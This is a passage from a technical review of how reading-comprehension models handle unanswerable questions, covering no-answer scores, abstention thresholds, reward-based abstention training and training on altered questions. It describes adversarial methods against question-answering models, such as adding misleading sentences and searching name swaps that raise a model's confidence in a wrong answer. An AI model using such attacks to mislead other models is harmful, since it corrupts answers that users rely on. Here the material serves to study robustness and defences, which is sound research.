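Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, arrived at the no-answer option while working on a different problem. Their system read several paragraphs separately and returned the answer with the highest score, but scores from different paragraphs were not comparable. For the question "Who was Warsz?", a model scored the correct answer, "nobleman", in one paragraph lower than "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" in another. They suggest two reasons. Ordinary training does not stop a model from scoring every span in one paragraph higher than every span in another, and a model that has seen only paragraphs with answers may rely on shortcuts that work only when there is an answer.

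One remedy uses a small network to compute a no-answer score $z$ for each paragraph from three weighted averages of the paragraph's word vectors. The first average gives more weight to likely first words of an answer, the second to likely last words, and the third uses weights that the model learns separately. The word vectors already reflect the question, so $z$, unlike $\beta$, can change when the question changes.

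A single softmax then covers $z$ and all the spans. Let $s$ and $e$ be the correct first and last words, and let $\delta$ be 1 if the question has an answer and 0 if not. The loss is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\log \frac{(1-\delta)\,e^{z} + \delta\, e^{a_s + b_e}}{e^{z} + \sum_{k}\sum_{l} e^{a_k + b_l}}$$

(The paper prints each exponent as a product of two scores, but its derivation works only with sums.)

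When the question has an answer, the loss is the usual one, except that the correct span also competes with the no-answer option. When it has none, the loss is $-\log P(\text{none})$, and training raises the no-answer score $z$ and lowers the score of every span. The gradient on each span's score equals the span's probability, so training lowers the score of a confident wrong answer most. Training on SQuAD 1.1 never lowers every span's score at once, because all of its questions have answers.

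Adding the no-answer option barely changed F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions (80.7 with it, 80.8 without). Clark and Gardner got better results in choosing among paragraphs by applying one softmax over the spans of several paragraphs. This makes scores comparable across paragraphs, but the system still has to return a span from one of them.

### BERT's null span and its threshold

Devlin and colleagues added no new parameters at all. BERT's input always begins with a special marker, and the network computes a vector $C$ for this marker, as it does for each word. They treated an unanswerable question as one whose answer starts and ends at the marker. The no-answer score and the score of the best real span are then

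$$s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C \qquad\qquad \hat{s} = \max_{i \le j}\,(S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j)$$

where $S$ and $E$ are the vectors that BERT already uses to score first and last words. The model answers only if

$$\hat{s} > s_{\text{null}} + \tau$$

After training, Devlin and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to the value that gave the highest F1 on the development questions.

When Rajpurkar and colleagues tested the two older designs on SQuAD 2.0, they similarly had the models abstain if the no-answer probability exceeded a tuned threshold. This worked slightly better than returning the most probable output, possibly because a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with half of the test questions.

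### One question at two thresholds

The lighthouse passage dates the building to 1871 and the repair to 1902, but it does not answer "When did Anna Brandt paint the Port Ellery lighthouse?" Suppose the model considers three spans and gives these invented scores:

| Output | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1871" | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.509 |
| "in 1871" | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.114 |
| "1902" | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.069 |
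| No answer | 5.5 | 244.7 | 0.309 |

The best span scores 0.5 points higher than the no-answer option. With $\tau = 0$, the model returns "1871", which is wrong. With $\tau = 1$, the span would need a score above 6.5, so the model abstains.

A stricter threshold also costs some correct answers. The next table adds the original question and a paraphrase that the model finds harder:

| Question | Best span | No answer | Gap | Decision at $\tau = 0$ | Decision at $\tau = 1$ |
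|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When did Anna Brandt build the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Answers, correctly | Answers, correctly |
| "In what year did the Port Ellery lighthouse go up?" | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | Answers, correctly | Abstains, wrongly |
| "When did Anna Brandt paint the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Answers, wrongly | Abstains, correctly |

A threshold of 0.6 would get all three right. But the same threshold applies to thousands of questions, and the gap will be larger for some unanswerable ones than for some answerable ones.

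### What a threshold on probability cannot do

A simpler rule ignores the no-answer score and accepts an answer whenever its probability is at least some limit $\theta$. Levy and colleagues used a rule of this kind as an optional addition to their model. It has a strict limit when someone alters the question. Let $\hat{y}$ be the answer to the original question $q$ about passage $t$, and suppose that the altered question $q'$ makes the same answer more probable. Then

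$$P(\hat{y} \mid t, q') > P(\hat{y} \mid t, q) \ge \theta$$

for every $\theta$ that accepts the original answer, so each of these limits accepts the altered one too. BERT's confidence in "San Mateo" was 0.98 when the question named Fort Caroline and 0.99 when it named Robert Oppenheimer. A limit of 0.97 accepts both answers and a limit of 0.995 rejects both. A limit of 0.985 rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one. Transforming the probabilities with any increasing function doesn't help, because it leaves them in the same order.

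In Welbl and colleagues' search, an altered question counted as a success only if it raised the probability of the old answer. Any probability threshold that rejected the old answer to the altered question would therefore also have rejected the answer to the original question. A threshold can still catch alterations that make the model less confident.

The argument does not carry over strictly to BERT's own rule, which uses the gap between two scores. The gap equals the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

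$$\hat{s} - s_{\text{null}} = \ln \frac{P(\hat{y})}{P(\text{none})}$$

The probabilities of the old answer and of no answer can both rise if the other spans lose enough probability. Suppose that for the original question "1871" has a probability of 0.60, no answer has 0.10 and the other spans share 0.30. After the question is altered, these become 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. The model is now more confident in "1871", but the gap in log-probability between "1871" and no answer has fallen from $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ to $\ln 2.17 \approx 0.77$. With a threshold of 1, the model answers the original question but not the altered one.

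An answer with a probability of 0.99 leaves at most 0.01 for no answer, so the gap between their log probabilities is at least $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. To reject the Oppenheimer answer, the threshold $\tau$ would have to be above 4.6. The model would then refuse every answer less than 99 times as probable as no answer, probably including many correct ones. Welbl and colleagues published error rates based only on the answer's probability, so their results don't show how many of the altered questions a reasonable threshold on the gap would catch.

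### Separate losses and a verifier

Another way around the limit is to use evidence other than the reading model's own span scores. In *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018), a reading model proposes an answer and a second model, the verifier, checks it against the text.

They first changed how the reading model learns. In a shared softmax, a very high span score forces the no-answer probability down, even if $z$ is high too. If the span score is overconfident, the judgement about answerability suffers. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the joint loss and added two others. The first trains only $z$, using the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to turn it into a probability without reference to the spans:

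$$L_{\text{no-answer}} = -(1-\delta)\log \sigma(z) - \delta \log\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)$$

The other trains only the choice of span. The verifier needs a proposed answer to every question, including unanswerable ones, so this loss treats the plausible answers that SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers highlighted as if they were correct. To keep this from interfering with the no-answer score, the model computes a second set of start and end scores, $\tilde{a}$ and $\tilde{b}$:

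$$L_{\text{span}} = -\log \frac{e^{\tilde{a}_{\tilde{s}} + \tilde{b}_{\tilde{e}}}}{\sum_k \sum_l e^{\tilde{a}_k + \tilde{b}_l}}$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ and $\tilde{e}$ mark the correct answer if there is one and the plausible answer if not. The total loss is $L_{\text{joint}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{span}} + L_{\text{no-answer}}$. Hu and colleagues chose the weights on the development set.

The verifier receives the question, the proposed answer and the sentence that contains it, and outputs a probability that the question has no answer. The system averages this with the reading model's no-answer probability and abstains if the average is above a tuned limit. In the example about painting the lighthouse, the reading model's no-answer probability was 0.309. If the verifier gave 0.80 because the sentence contains "built" and not "painted", the average would be about 0.55, and the system would abstain at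 a limit of 0.5.

The argument about probability limits doesn't apply here, because a swapped name could raise the reading model's confidence and still alarm the verifier. In practice the verifier helped in a different way. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all the development questions:

| System | Answerable, but the system abstained | Answerable, but the answer was wrong | Unanswerable, but the system answered |
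|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model with the added losses | 13.2% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| The same with the verifier | 10.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% |

Hu and colleagues added the verifier to catch unsupported answers, but it mostly restored answers that the reading model would have withheld. The complete system still answered about a fifth of the unanswerable questions. That share depends partly on the abstention threshold, which they tuned for F1. A stricter threshold would have led the system to answer fewer unanswerable questions but also to leave more answerable ones unanswered.

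They also read 50 of the unanswerable questions that the system wrongly answered. None of these contained an added or removed negation, compared with 9 percent of all unanswerable questions, and 8 percent contained an antonym, compared with 20 percent. Swapped names, numbers and dates accounted for 24 percent of the errors and 21 percent of all unanswerable questions. So the system did well on edits marked by a single telltale word, but apparently no better than average on swapped names, the kind of edit that Welbl and colleagues later used in their search.

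Later systems kept the idea of a separate check. Zhang, Yang and Zhao (2020), in *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, introduced Retro-Reader, the model that Asai and Choi tested. It makes an initial judgement of whether there is an answer in a quick first reading, then verifies the answer in a closer second reading.

### Results on SQuAD 2.0

The original designs scored as follows on the test questions. ELMo is a set of word vectors from a separately trained language model.

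| Design | No-answer score | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining on every question | None | 48.9 |
| Levy and colleagues | Learned constant | 62.1 |
| Clark and Gardner | Computed from the paragraph | 62.3 |
| Clark and Gardner, with ELMo | Computed from the paragraph | 66.3 |
| Hu and colleagues, with ELMo | Separate losses and a verifier | 74.2 |
| Devlin and colleagues | Null span | 83.1 |
| People | None | 89.5 |

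The underlying reading models improved along with the no-answer designs, so these scores don't provide a ranking of the designs. On the development questions, Clark and Gardner's design with ELMo scored 67.6. The reading model that Hu and colleagues used scored 71.9 with the same kind of joint loss. Adding the two additional losses raised this to 73.7, and adding the verifier raised it to 74.8. More than half of the 7.2-point improvement therefore came from a better reading model. BERT then gained far more with one of the simplest designs in the table, presumably because of its general training on a large amount of text.

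A model's score also depends on how the unanswerable questions were made. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested Clark and Gardner's model on SQuAD 1.1 with two kinds of automatically generated unanswerable questions. It scored 83.0 when they paired questions with the wrong paragraph and 89.6 when a program swapped words by rule. It scored 67.6 when crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions.

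### A penalty for wrong answers

A large language model can already write that the passage does not contain the answer, so it needs training that encourages this reply more than it needs a separate no-answer output. Reinforcement learning can provide that training. The model writes replies, a program scores each one with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

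Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p(1+c) - c$$

Answering pays when this is greater than 0, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, the break-even point is 0, so the model should always guess. The break-even point rises to 0.5 for $c = 1$, 0.75 for $c = 3$ and 0.8 for $c = 4$.

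In the earlier example of a passage that probably contained no answer, the model's confidence in "1871" was 0.844, but the chance that this answer was right was only about 0.25. With $c = 1$, the expected reward for answering is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, so the model should abstain. If $p$ were set to the model's confidence instead, the expected reward would be calculated as 0.844 − 0.156 = 0.688, and the model would answer. The rule therefore works only if $p$ accounts for the chance that the question has no answer.

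### Three training studies

Arora and colleagues scored a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention $k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. This is the same scheme on a different scale, with $k = c/(1+c)$, so the break-even point is $k$.

Training on this reward directly proved unreliable. In a maze game with an easy safe exit, standard methods soon produced a program that always took the exit if $k$ was 0.3 or more, and at 0.1 one of these methods produced a program that almost never took it. A program that takes the exit nearly every time seldom tries anything else, so it gets almost no feedback that could change its behaviour. The researchers therefore trained on a different objective:

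$$J = (1-k)\log P(\text{correct}) + k \log\big(1 - P(\text{wrong})\big)$$

The first term becomes very negative if the model stops getting answers right, which keeps it from abstaining on everything. The break-even point stays the same, but the model should now sometimes attempt problems below it. If attempts at a problem succeed with probability $p$ below $k$, $J$ is highest when the model attempts the problem with probability $(1-k)/(1-p)$. With $k = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, it should try 40 percent of the time.

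Arora and colleagues trained small language models on mathematics with five values of $k$ at once, adding an instruction to each problem that said how cautious to be. For $k = 0.8$, the instruction included "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, compared with training that rewarded only success. Correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since at most 20.9 percent of the answers had been correct before, the model lost at least about 15 percent of its correct answers. It was right on at most two-thirds of the problems it still attempted. A model that answered only above a break-even point of 0.8 should be right more often, but the softer objective allows some attempts below that point.

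Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested TruthRL, an existing training method that uses the reward with $c = 1$, on three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.29 percent of the questions that a trained model declined were ones it had answered wrongly before training. It had answered the other 15.7 percent correctly. In one of the nine combinations of model and question set, the trained model declined 27.3 percent of the questions. If the average holds there, about 4 percent of all questions were ones the model had answered correctly before training but then declined.

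They then compared this with withholding the original model's least confident answers, setting the threshold so that both methods answered the same number of questions. For their best measure of confidence, they asked the model the same question several times and checked how much the answers differed in meaning. With this measure, 84.64 percent of the withheld answers were wrong, practically the same as for TruthRL. With a simple measure based on the probability of the answer's words, only 59.47 percent were wrong.

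The trained models were still more accurate on the questions they answered, because training had also improved their answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to abstain gave TruthRL no real advantage in choosing which answers to withhold. They propose training for accuracy alone and applying a threshold afterwards, which gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. This method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, so its advantage is modest. But a threshold is easy to adjust, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed how often it answered. The break-even formula describes the behaviour the reward favours, which training may not produce.

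In the third study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used questions with labels that say whether they are answerable. About 60 percent of their training questions were unanswerable. Some were school mathematics problems with one necessary value removed, and others came from *AbstentionBench*. Their reward was

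$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,A - 0.5\,R$$

$A$ is 1 if the model correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the share of the written reasoning that comes after the model first mentions that information is missing, and it penalizes the model for continuing past that point.

Across four reasoning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points. (The abstract lists the improvement as 14.7 percent.) Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A reward for $A$ alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while a reward that only penalized long replies lowered accuracy by 9. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt included a warning that information might be missing, so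 the gains could be smaller in other settings.

### Noticing a bad question or doubting oneself

A model can have a low chance of being right because the question has no answer or because the question is too hard for it. A reward of 1, 0 or $-c$ treats these cases alike, but the labelled reward does not. Let $u$ be the chance that the question has an answer and $v$ the chance that the model gets it right if it does. Leaving out the term for long reasoning, the labelled reward favours answering when $uv > 1 - u$. The table compares it with the penalty scheme at $c = 1$:

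| Question | $u$ | $v$ | Chance of being right | Penalty of 1 for wrong answers | Labelled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse question that the passage may not answer | 0.30 | 0.844 | 0.25 | Abstain | Abstain |
| Hard problem that certainly has an answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Abstain | Answer |

The competition problems used by Arora and colleagues all have answers, so $u$ is always 1 and a model can do well without learning to estimate it. The model learns instead to judge $v$, its own ability. The replies they quote fit this. On a geometry problem, the trained model wrote, "I'm not confident in solving this problem at this moment," but did not suggest that anything was wrong with the problem.

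Abstaining when confidence is low would catch some altered questions, but only those that make the model less confident. If a riddle has been changed so that its trick no longer applies, and the model is still confident in the memorized answer, a penalty for wrong answers won't lead it to abstain unless it was penalized for similar mistakes in training. The findings on TruthRL are consistent with this, because the trained models chose which answers to withhold about as well as a good confidence threshold does, although they may not have withheld the same ones. To the extent that such a model relies on confidence, it will miss altered questions that leave its confidence high, as an extractive reading model with a confidence threshold does.

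The labelled reward directly encourages a model to check the question, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their models could often do this before training. On unanswerable questions, the models' reasoning first mentioned the missing information within about its first quarter, then continued, sometimes with an invented typical value for the missing number. After training, the reasoning of the models with about 4 billion parameters mentioned the gap at roughly the same point but stopped sooner. This suggests that training mainly changed what the models did after detecting the gap. Slobodkin and colleagues had similarly found signs of unanswerability inside models that answered anyway.

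Each mathematics problem with a missing value is paired with its complete original, so the pairs could be used to check directly whether a trained model answers the original and abstains on the altered version. The main results of Tsvilodub and colleagues are averages over both benchmarks, which cannot show how often a model did both for the same pair.

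## Training on altered questions that have no answer

Models can learn when to abstain by training on unanswerable questions. Crowdworkers wrote these questions for SQuAD 2.0, but a program can make as many as needed by replacing words in existing questions. A model trained on them may learn to recognize the program's edits instead of checking whether the passage supports an answer.

### Two early warnings

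Jia and Liang met this problem in 2017 when they tried to protect BiDAF against AddSent, their procedure for adding a misleading sentence to the passage. They generated such a sentence for every training question, leaving out the crowdworkers' corrections because of the cost. They then trained one BiDAF model on the ordinary and altered examples together, and another on the ordinary examples alone. The F1 scores were:

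| Test passages | Ordinary training | Training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Almost all of the improvement in the second row disappeared on a modified version of AddSent with only two small changes. It put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end, and it used a different list of fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. They made both changes at once, so we don't know which shortcut mattered more. According to Zhou and colleagues, other researchers later made the added sentences more varied to keep models from learning such shortcuts.

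The second warning is that unanswerable questions made by rule can be much easier than ones written by people. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared human-written questions with ones that a program made by AddSent's rules, keeping the answerable test questions the same. Their three models had F1 scores of 84.8, 84.8 and 89.6 with the rule-made questions, compared with 62.6, 64.8 and 67.6 with the human-written ones.

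Each model in this comparison was trained and tested on the same kind of unanswerable question. The results show that a model can easily learn to detect rule-made questions, but not how well a model trained on them would do on human-written ones. The score of 89.6 calls for caution because a model could reach a similar score after training on any program's edits and still be poor at noticing the changes that people make.

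### Adding altered questions to the loss

Welbl and colleagues tried to train BERT out of the failures that their search had found. They kept the usual training questions, $\Omega$, and added a second set, $\Omega'$, of questions in which a program had replaced a name. Every question in the second set had the label "no answer". The loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\Omega) + \lambda\, L(\Omega')$$

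where $L$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered questions. Welbl and colleagues tried eight values from 0 to 2, and 0.25 worked best.

The invented lighthouse example shows why this training could make a model's answers depend on names. The model gave "1871" a probability of 0.831 for the original question and 0.843 after the name changed, when "no answer" had only 0.019. Training on the original question pushes the score of "1871" up with a strength of 1 − 0.831, or about 0.17. Training on the altered question pushes it down with a strength of 0.25 × 0.843, or about 0.21. If the model treats the two questions alike, the pushes nearly cancel and neither loss improves much. Both losses can become small only if the changed name affects the scores.

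Welbl and colleagues made altered questions for data augmentation by replacing names at random. For adversarial training, they ran a small version of their search against the model as it trained and used the altered questions that succeeded. The error rates below are the share of answered questions for which a search with 32 or 256 candidate names succeeded. All figures are percentages or F1 scores.

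| Training | Error rate, 32 names | Error rate, 256 names | F1, answerable | Score, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, ordinary | 44.0 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, random swaps | 4.5 | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, searched swaps | 11.0 | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| NewsQA, ordinary | 34.2 | 37.3 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| NewsQA, random swaps | 7.1 | 20.8 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
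| NewsQA, searched swaps | 20.1 | 29.1 | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Random swaps cut the error rate on SQuAD 2.0 by about two-thirds and worked better than searched swaps on both datasets. This is surprising, since the searched swaps are the ones the model gets wrong. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model may overfit to the search. Another possible reason is that the search produces altered versions only of the questions where it succeeds, so the model sees a narrower range of altered questions.

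Training on random swaps makes the errors rarer but does not eliminate them. On SQuAD 2.0, the error rate after this training rose from 11.9 percent with a search over 128 names to 18.9 percent with 256. With ordinary training, the same doubling added only 2 points. A longer search would probably find quite a few more failures in the model trained on random swaps.

Abstaining more often can't explain much of the drop in the trained model's error rate, even though the rate excludes questions on which the model abstains. The model trained on random swaps answered about 280 fewer of the development set's 5,945 unanswerable questions than ordinary BERT did. Suppose that it also abstained on 300 more of the answerable ones, and that the search had succeeded against ordinary BERT on all 580. If ordinary BERT answered about 7,000 questions in total, removing these 580 would lower its error rate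 only from 54.7 to about 51 percent.

### The cost in refused answers

Overall F1 stayed at 76.5 with random swaps, but F1 on answerable questions fell by 4.9 points and the score on unanswerable ones rose by 4.7. The two changes canceled out because SQuAD 2.0's development set contains about equal numbers of each type.

Most users probably ask a different mixture. If a share $a$ of the questions can be answered, training on random swaps changes the overall score by

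$$-4.9\,a + 4.7\,(1-a)$$

which is positive only when $a$ is below about 0.49. For searched swaps, the loss on answerable questions is 0.7 points and the gain on the others is 1.1, so the break-even point is about 0.61. If 90 percent of the questions had answers, ordinary BERT would score about 77.0, the model trained on searched swaps 76.5 and the one trained on random swaps about 73. The better defence against altered questions is therefore the more expensive one for a user who mostly asks sensible questions.

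This pattern did not hold on NewsQA, where random swaps slightly improved both scores, while searched swaps lowered F1 on answerable questions by 2.7 points. Welbl and colleagues set each model's abstention threshold on data with the same mix of answerable and unanswerable questions as the dataset. A user who expected few unanswerable questions could lower the threshold and might recover some of the lost answers.

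### New names and missing competitors

BERT had not merely learned which names the program tended to insert, a concern raised by Jia and Liang's experience. Welbl and colleagues checked this with an equally large set of names from Wikipedia, none of which had appeared in the training swaps. With 256 of these names, the error rate on SQuAD 2.0 was 51.7 percent for ordinary BERT, 20.7 percent after training on random swaps and 23.8 percent after training on searched ones. On NewsQA, the rates were 36.2, 17.5 and 28.5 percent.

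But the model may have learned a broader shortcut, which is to abstain whenever the question contains a name that is missing from the passage. This could work well because nearly all the inserted names come from other articles. The new names are also missing from the passage, so this test cannot rule the shortcut out. The shortcut would fail on "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" if the passage mentioned a fourth report but gave no projection from it. It could also lead a model to refuse good questions that call someone by a different name than the passage does, which might explain some of the lost F1 on answerable questions.

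Another of their experiments provides better evidence that the model came to use more of the question. They added random swaps to biased SQuAD 1.1 data of the kind described earlier, in which each passage contains only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number. They then tested BERT Base on passages with several candidates. These are the F1 scores:

| Type of answer | Biased training | Biased training with random swaps | Training without the bias |
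|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

In the biased training data, the model can answer correctly without using the rest of the question. Adding an altered question about the same passage changes this, because the number is then right for one question and wrong for the other. The test questions all have answers, so the model could not have improved by abstaining more often. The 10.9-point gain on numbers is therefore strong evidence that it used more of the question.

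The gain recovers only about a third of the performance lost to the bias on numbers and dates, and about a quarter on people. A second version of the experiment followed the original setup for these data more closely. In that version, F1 on numbers rose by a similar amount, from 54.5 to 64.5, but F1 on people rose by only 0.3 points.

Training on altered questions also helped a little with misleading sentences added to the passage. A full-strength BERT Large improved from 66.0 to 70.3 F1 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. This gain is much smaller than the one BiDAF made by training on AddSent's own sentences, but it is more convincing because BERT had not seen misleading sentences of this kind in training.

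### When the label is wrong

This training labels every altered question as having no answer in the passage, and some of those labels are bound to be wrong. In Welbl and colleagues' hand check, the old answer was still correct after 5 percent of the name swaps and 15 percent of the part-of-speech swaps. Including such questions in $\Omega'$ trains the model to withhold correct answers.

These percentages describe alterations that made the model more confident in its old answer, so they are at best a rough guide to the noise in training. They may well overstate it for random swaps, because a model is more likely to keep its answer after a harmless edit. They also omit one kind of wrong label. The hand check counted an alteration as valid if the new question had no answer or a different one, but training labels both "no answer". If "her son" replaces "Anna Brandt" in a question about when someone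 worked on the lighthouse, the correct answer is "1902", but training teaches the model to abstain. This should be uncommon when a program draws from thousands of unrelated names, but it would happen often if the program took names from the passage.

The small weight $\lambda$ limits the harm. Suppose that a model cannot tell an original question from a harmless rewording of it, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of its altered versions are such rewordings with the wrong label. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer, and suppose the rest goes to "no answer". The part of the loss that concerns these questions is

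$$-\log p - \lambda\varepsilon \log(1-p)$$

and it is smallest when

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\lambda\varepsilon}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the model assigns the right answer a probability $p$ of 0.988 when 5 percent of the labels are wrong and 0.964 when 15 percent are. Even if every altered version were harmless, $p$ would still be 0.8, compared with one-third for $\lambda = 2$.

This calculation is reassuring only for models that recognize when a question has been reworded without changing its meaning. Other models can lower their loss further by answering the original question and abstaining on the reworded one, which is oversensitivity. This is a real danger, since BERT's performance on paraphrases collapsed when Zhou and colleagues trained it only on examples with a changed meaning. Welbl and colleagues kept the ordinary questions in their training, which should help, but they did not test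 on paraphrases.

Some human-written questions are mislabeled too. Rajpurkar and colleagues read a sample of questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 percent had an answer. The advantage of human-written questions lies more in their variety and difficulty than in the accuracy of their labels.

### Making the model less certain

Another approach is to train the model only to be less confident in its old answer, without specifying a correct output for the altered question. Feng and colleagues did this with questions that their program had shortened to a few words. For example, nobody can say what the right answer to "did" is, so a model should not be 91 percent sure of any answer to it.

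They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is

$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

over all possible answers $y$. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and highest when all answers are equally likely. In the first lighthouse example, where three spans had probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the entropy is about 0.52. If each had one-third, it would be about 1.10.

Starting from a trained model, they continued training to maximize

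$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $x$ is an ordinary question with its passage, $y$ is the correct answer and $\tilde{x}$ is a shortened question. For SQuAD, $\lambda$ was only 0.001. The model's score on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. The program could no longer shorten the questions as far without changing the answer, and their average length after shortening went from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The question about Tesla now ended up as "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52.

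The longer fragments also made more sense to people. Crowdworkers' F1 on the shortened questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. They preferred these fragments to random ones of the same length 62.75 percent of the time, up from 53.70 percent. So the model was relying more on words that people also need.

The program's choice of which words to delete mattered. When Feng and colleagues trained on randomly shortened questions of the same lengths, neither the score on ordinary questions nor the length of the fragments improved. Welbl and colleagues found the opposite for name swaps, where random changes worked best, possibly because random deletion usually damages a question so badly that the model is already uncertain, while a random name leaves a complete question that can still mislead it.

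The entropy objective is a limited remedy for overstability because the model in this experiment could not abstain. Even with lower confidence, it could still return the old span unless someone also set a confidence threshold for answering. Feng and colleagues also tested the objective on questions with words deleted, not on complete questions whose meaning had changed.

### Lowering the probability of the old reply

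A program that writes its own replies has no fixed list of spans over which to spread probability. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) worked with programs of this kind that were trained on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They altered a user's message by negating its main verb or replacing words with antonyms, so that "You need to install Ubuntu" became "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". They did not know the right reply to the altered message, but assumed that it should differ from the reply to the original.

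Let $s$ be the original message, $a$ the altered one and $t$ the reply to the original. For each example, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(t \mid s) + \alpha \max\big(0,\; M + \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid s)\big)$$

(The paper prints the first term without its minus sign.) The first term trains the model to give the old reply to the original message. The second is a max-margin loss, which is zero once the old reply is sufficiently less probable after the altered message than after the original. The margin $M$ sets how much less. Niu and Bansal used $M = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

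They scored replies by how well the technical verbs in them matched those in the reference reply. These F1 scores are generally very low because a support request can have many good replies. A lower score is better on altered messages because the reference is still the reply to the original message. Before training, the model scored 5.94 on the original messages and 6.06 on the negated ones, so the negation apparently didn't affect its replies. Training lowered the score on negated messages to 5.01, while the score on originals stayed about the same, at 6.07. On messages altered with antonyms, the score fell only from 5.85 to 5.43.

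These effects are real but small, possibly because the formula's margin is small. A margin of 0.1 in log probability requires only that the old reply be about 10 percent less probable after the change. In the lighthouse question, if "1871" has a probability of 0.844 for the original, the second term becomes zero once that probability falls to 0.764 for the altered version. The model would still wrongly answer "1871".

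Such a model could be overstable on every altered question and still have no failures in Welbl and colleagues' search, which counts a failure only if the altered question makes the old answer more probable. A larger margin would help, but the loss compares only two probabilities of the same reply, so that reply could still be the most probable one. The no-answer label avoids this problem because it specifies what the model should output instead.

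### Checking words against a dictionary

Zhou and colleagues use a method called posterior regularization, which adjusts the model's output using some of the missing knowledge. A program compares the question with the sentence that contains a proposed answer, and looks up pairs of words in WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of word meanings. Synonyms raise the probability of the answer, and antonyms or conflicting names lower it.

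If $p(y \mid x)$ is the reading model's probability for answer $y$, the adjusted probability is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(C\sum_l \lambda_l f_l(x,y)\big)}{Z}$$

where each $f_l$ is the result of one kind of check, $\lambda_l$ is its weight, $C$ is the overall strength of the adjustment and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are three checks, on names, on other descriptive words and on verbs. For names, $f$ adds up one value per pair of names, +1 for a match and −1 for a conflict, each multiplied by a weight from a small network that judges how important the pair is.

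Suppose someone asks "When did Carl Lund build the Port Ellery lighthouse?" and the model gives "1871" a probability of 0.60 and the no-answer option 0.40. "Carl Lund" conflicts with "Anna Brandt" in the passage, while "Port Ellery" matches. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, then $f$ is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. With $C$ and $\lambda_l$ equal to 1 and no adjustment to the no-answer option, the probability of "1871" becomes proportional to 0.60 × exp(−0.6), or about 0.33. Dividing by the total gives "1871" a probability of 0.45 and the no-answer option 0.55, so the model abstains. If the network had given "Port Ellery" the larger weight, the wrong answer would have become more probable.

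The checks compare the question with a whole sentence, so they cannot help the model choose between "1871" and "1902", which appear in the same sentence. They can only favor a different sentence or the no-answer option.

Unlike the entropy and max-margin objectives, this method uses labels. Zhou and colleagues trained the model and the checks on altered examples with known answers, including unanswerable questions. The databases seem to provide knowledge about kinds of change that the training examples lack. BERT trained only on paraphrases had an F1 of 48.8 on passages with misleading sentences without the checks and 77.2 with them. For BERT trained only on examples with changed meanings, the checks raised F1 on paraphrases from 26.4 to 66.1, still below the 73.1 of ordinary BERT.

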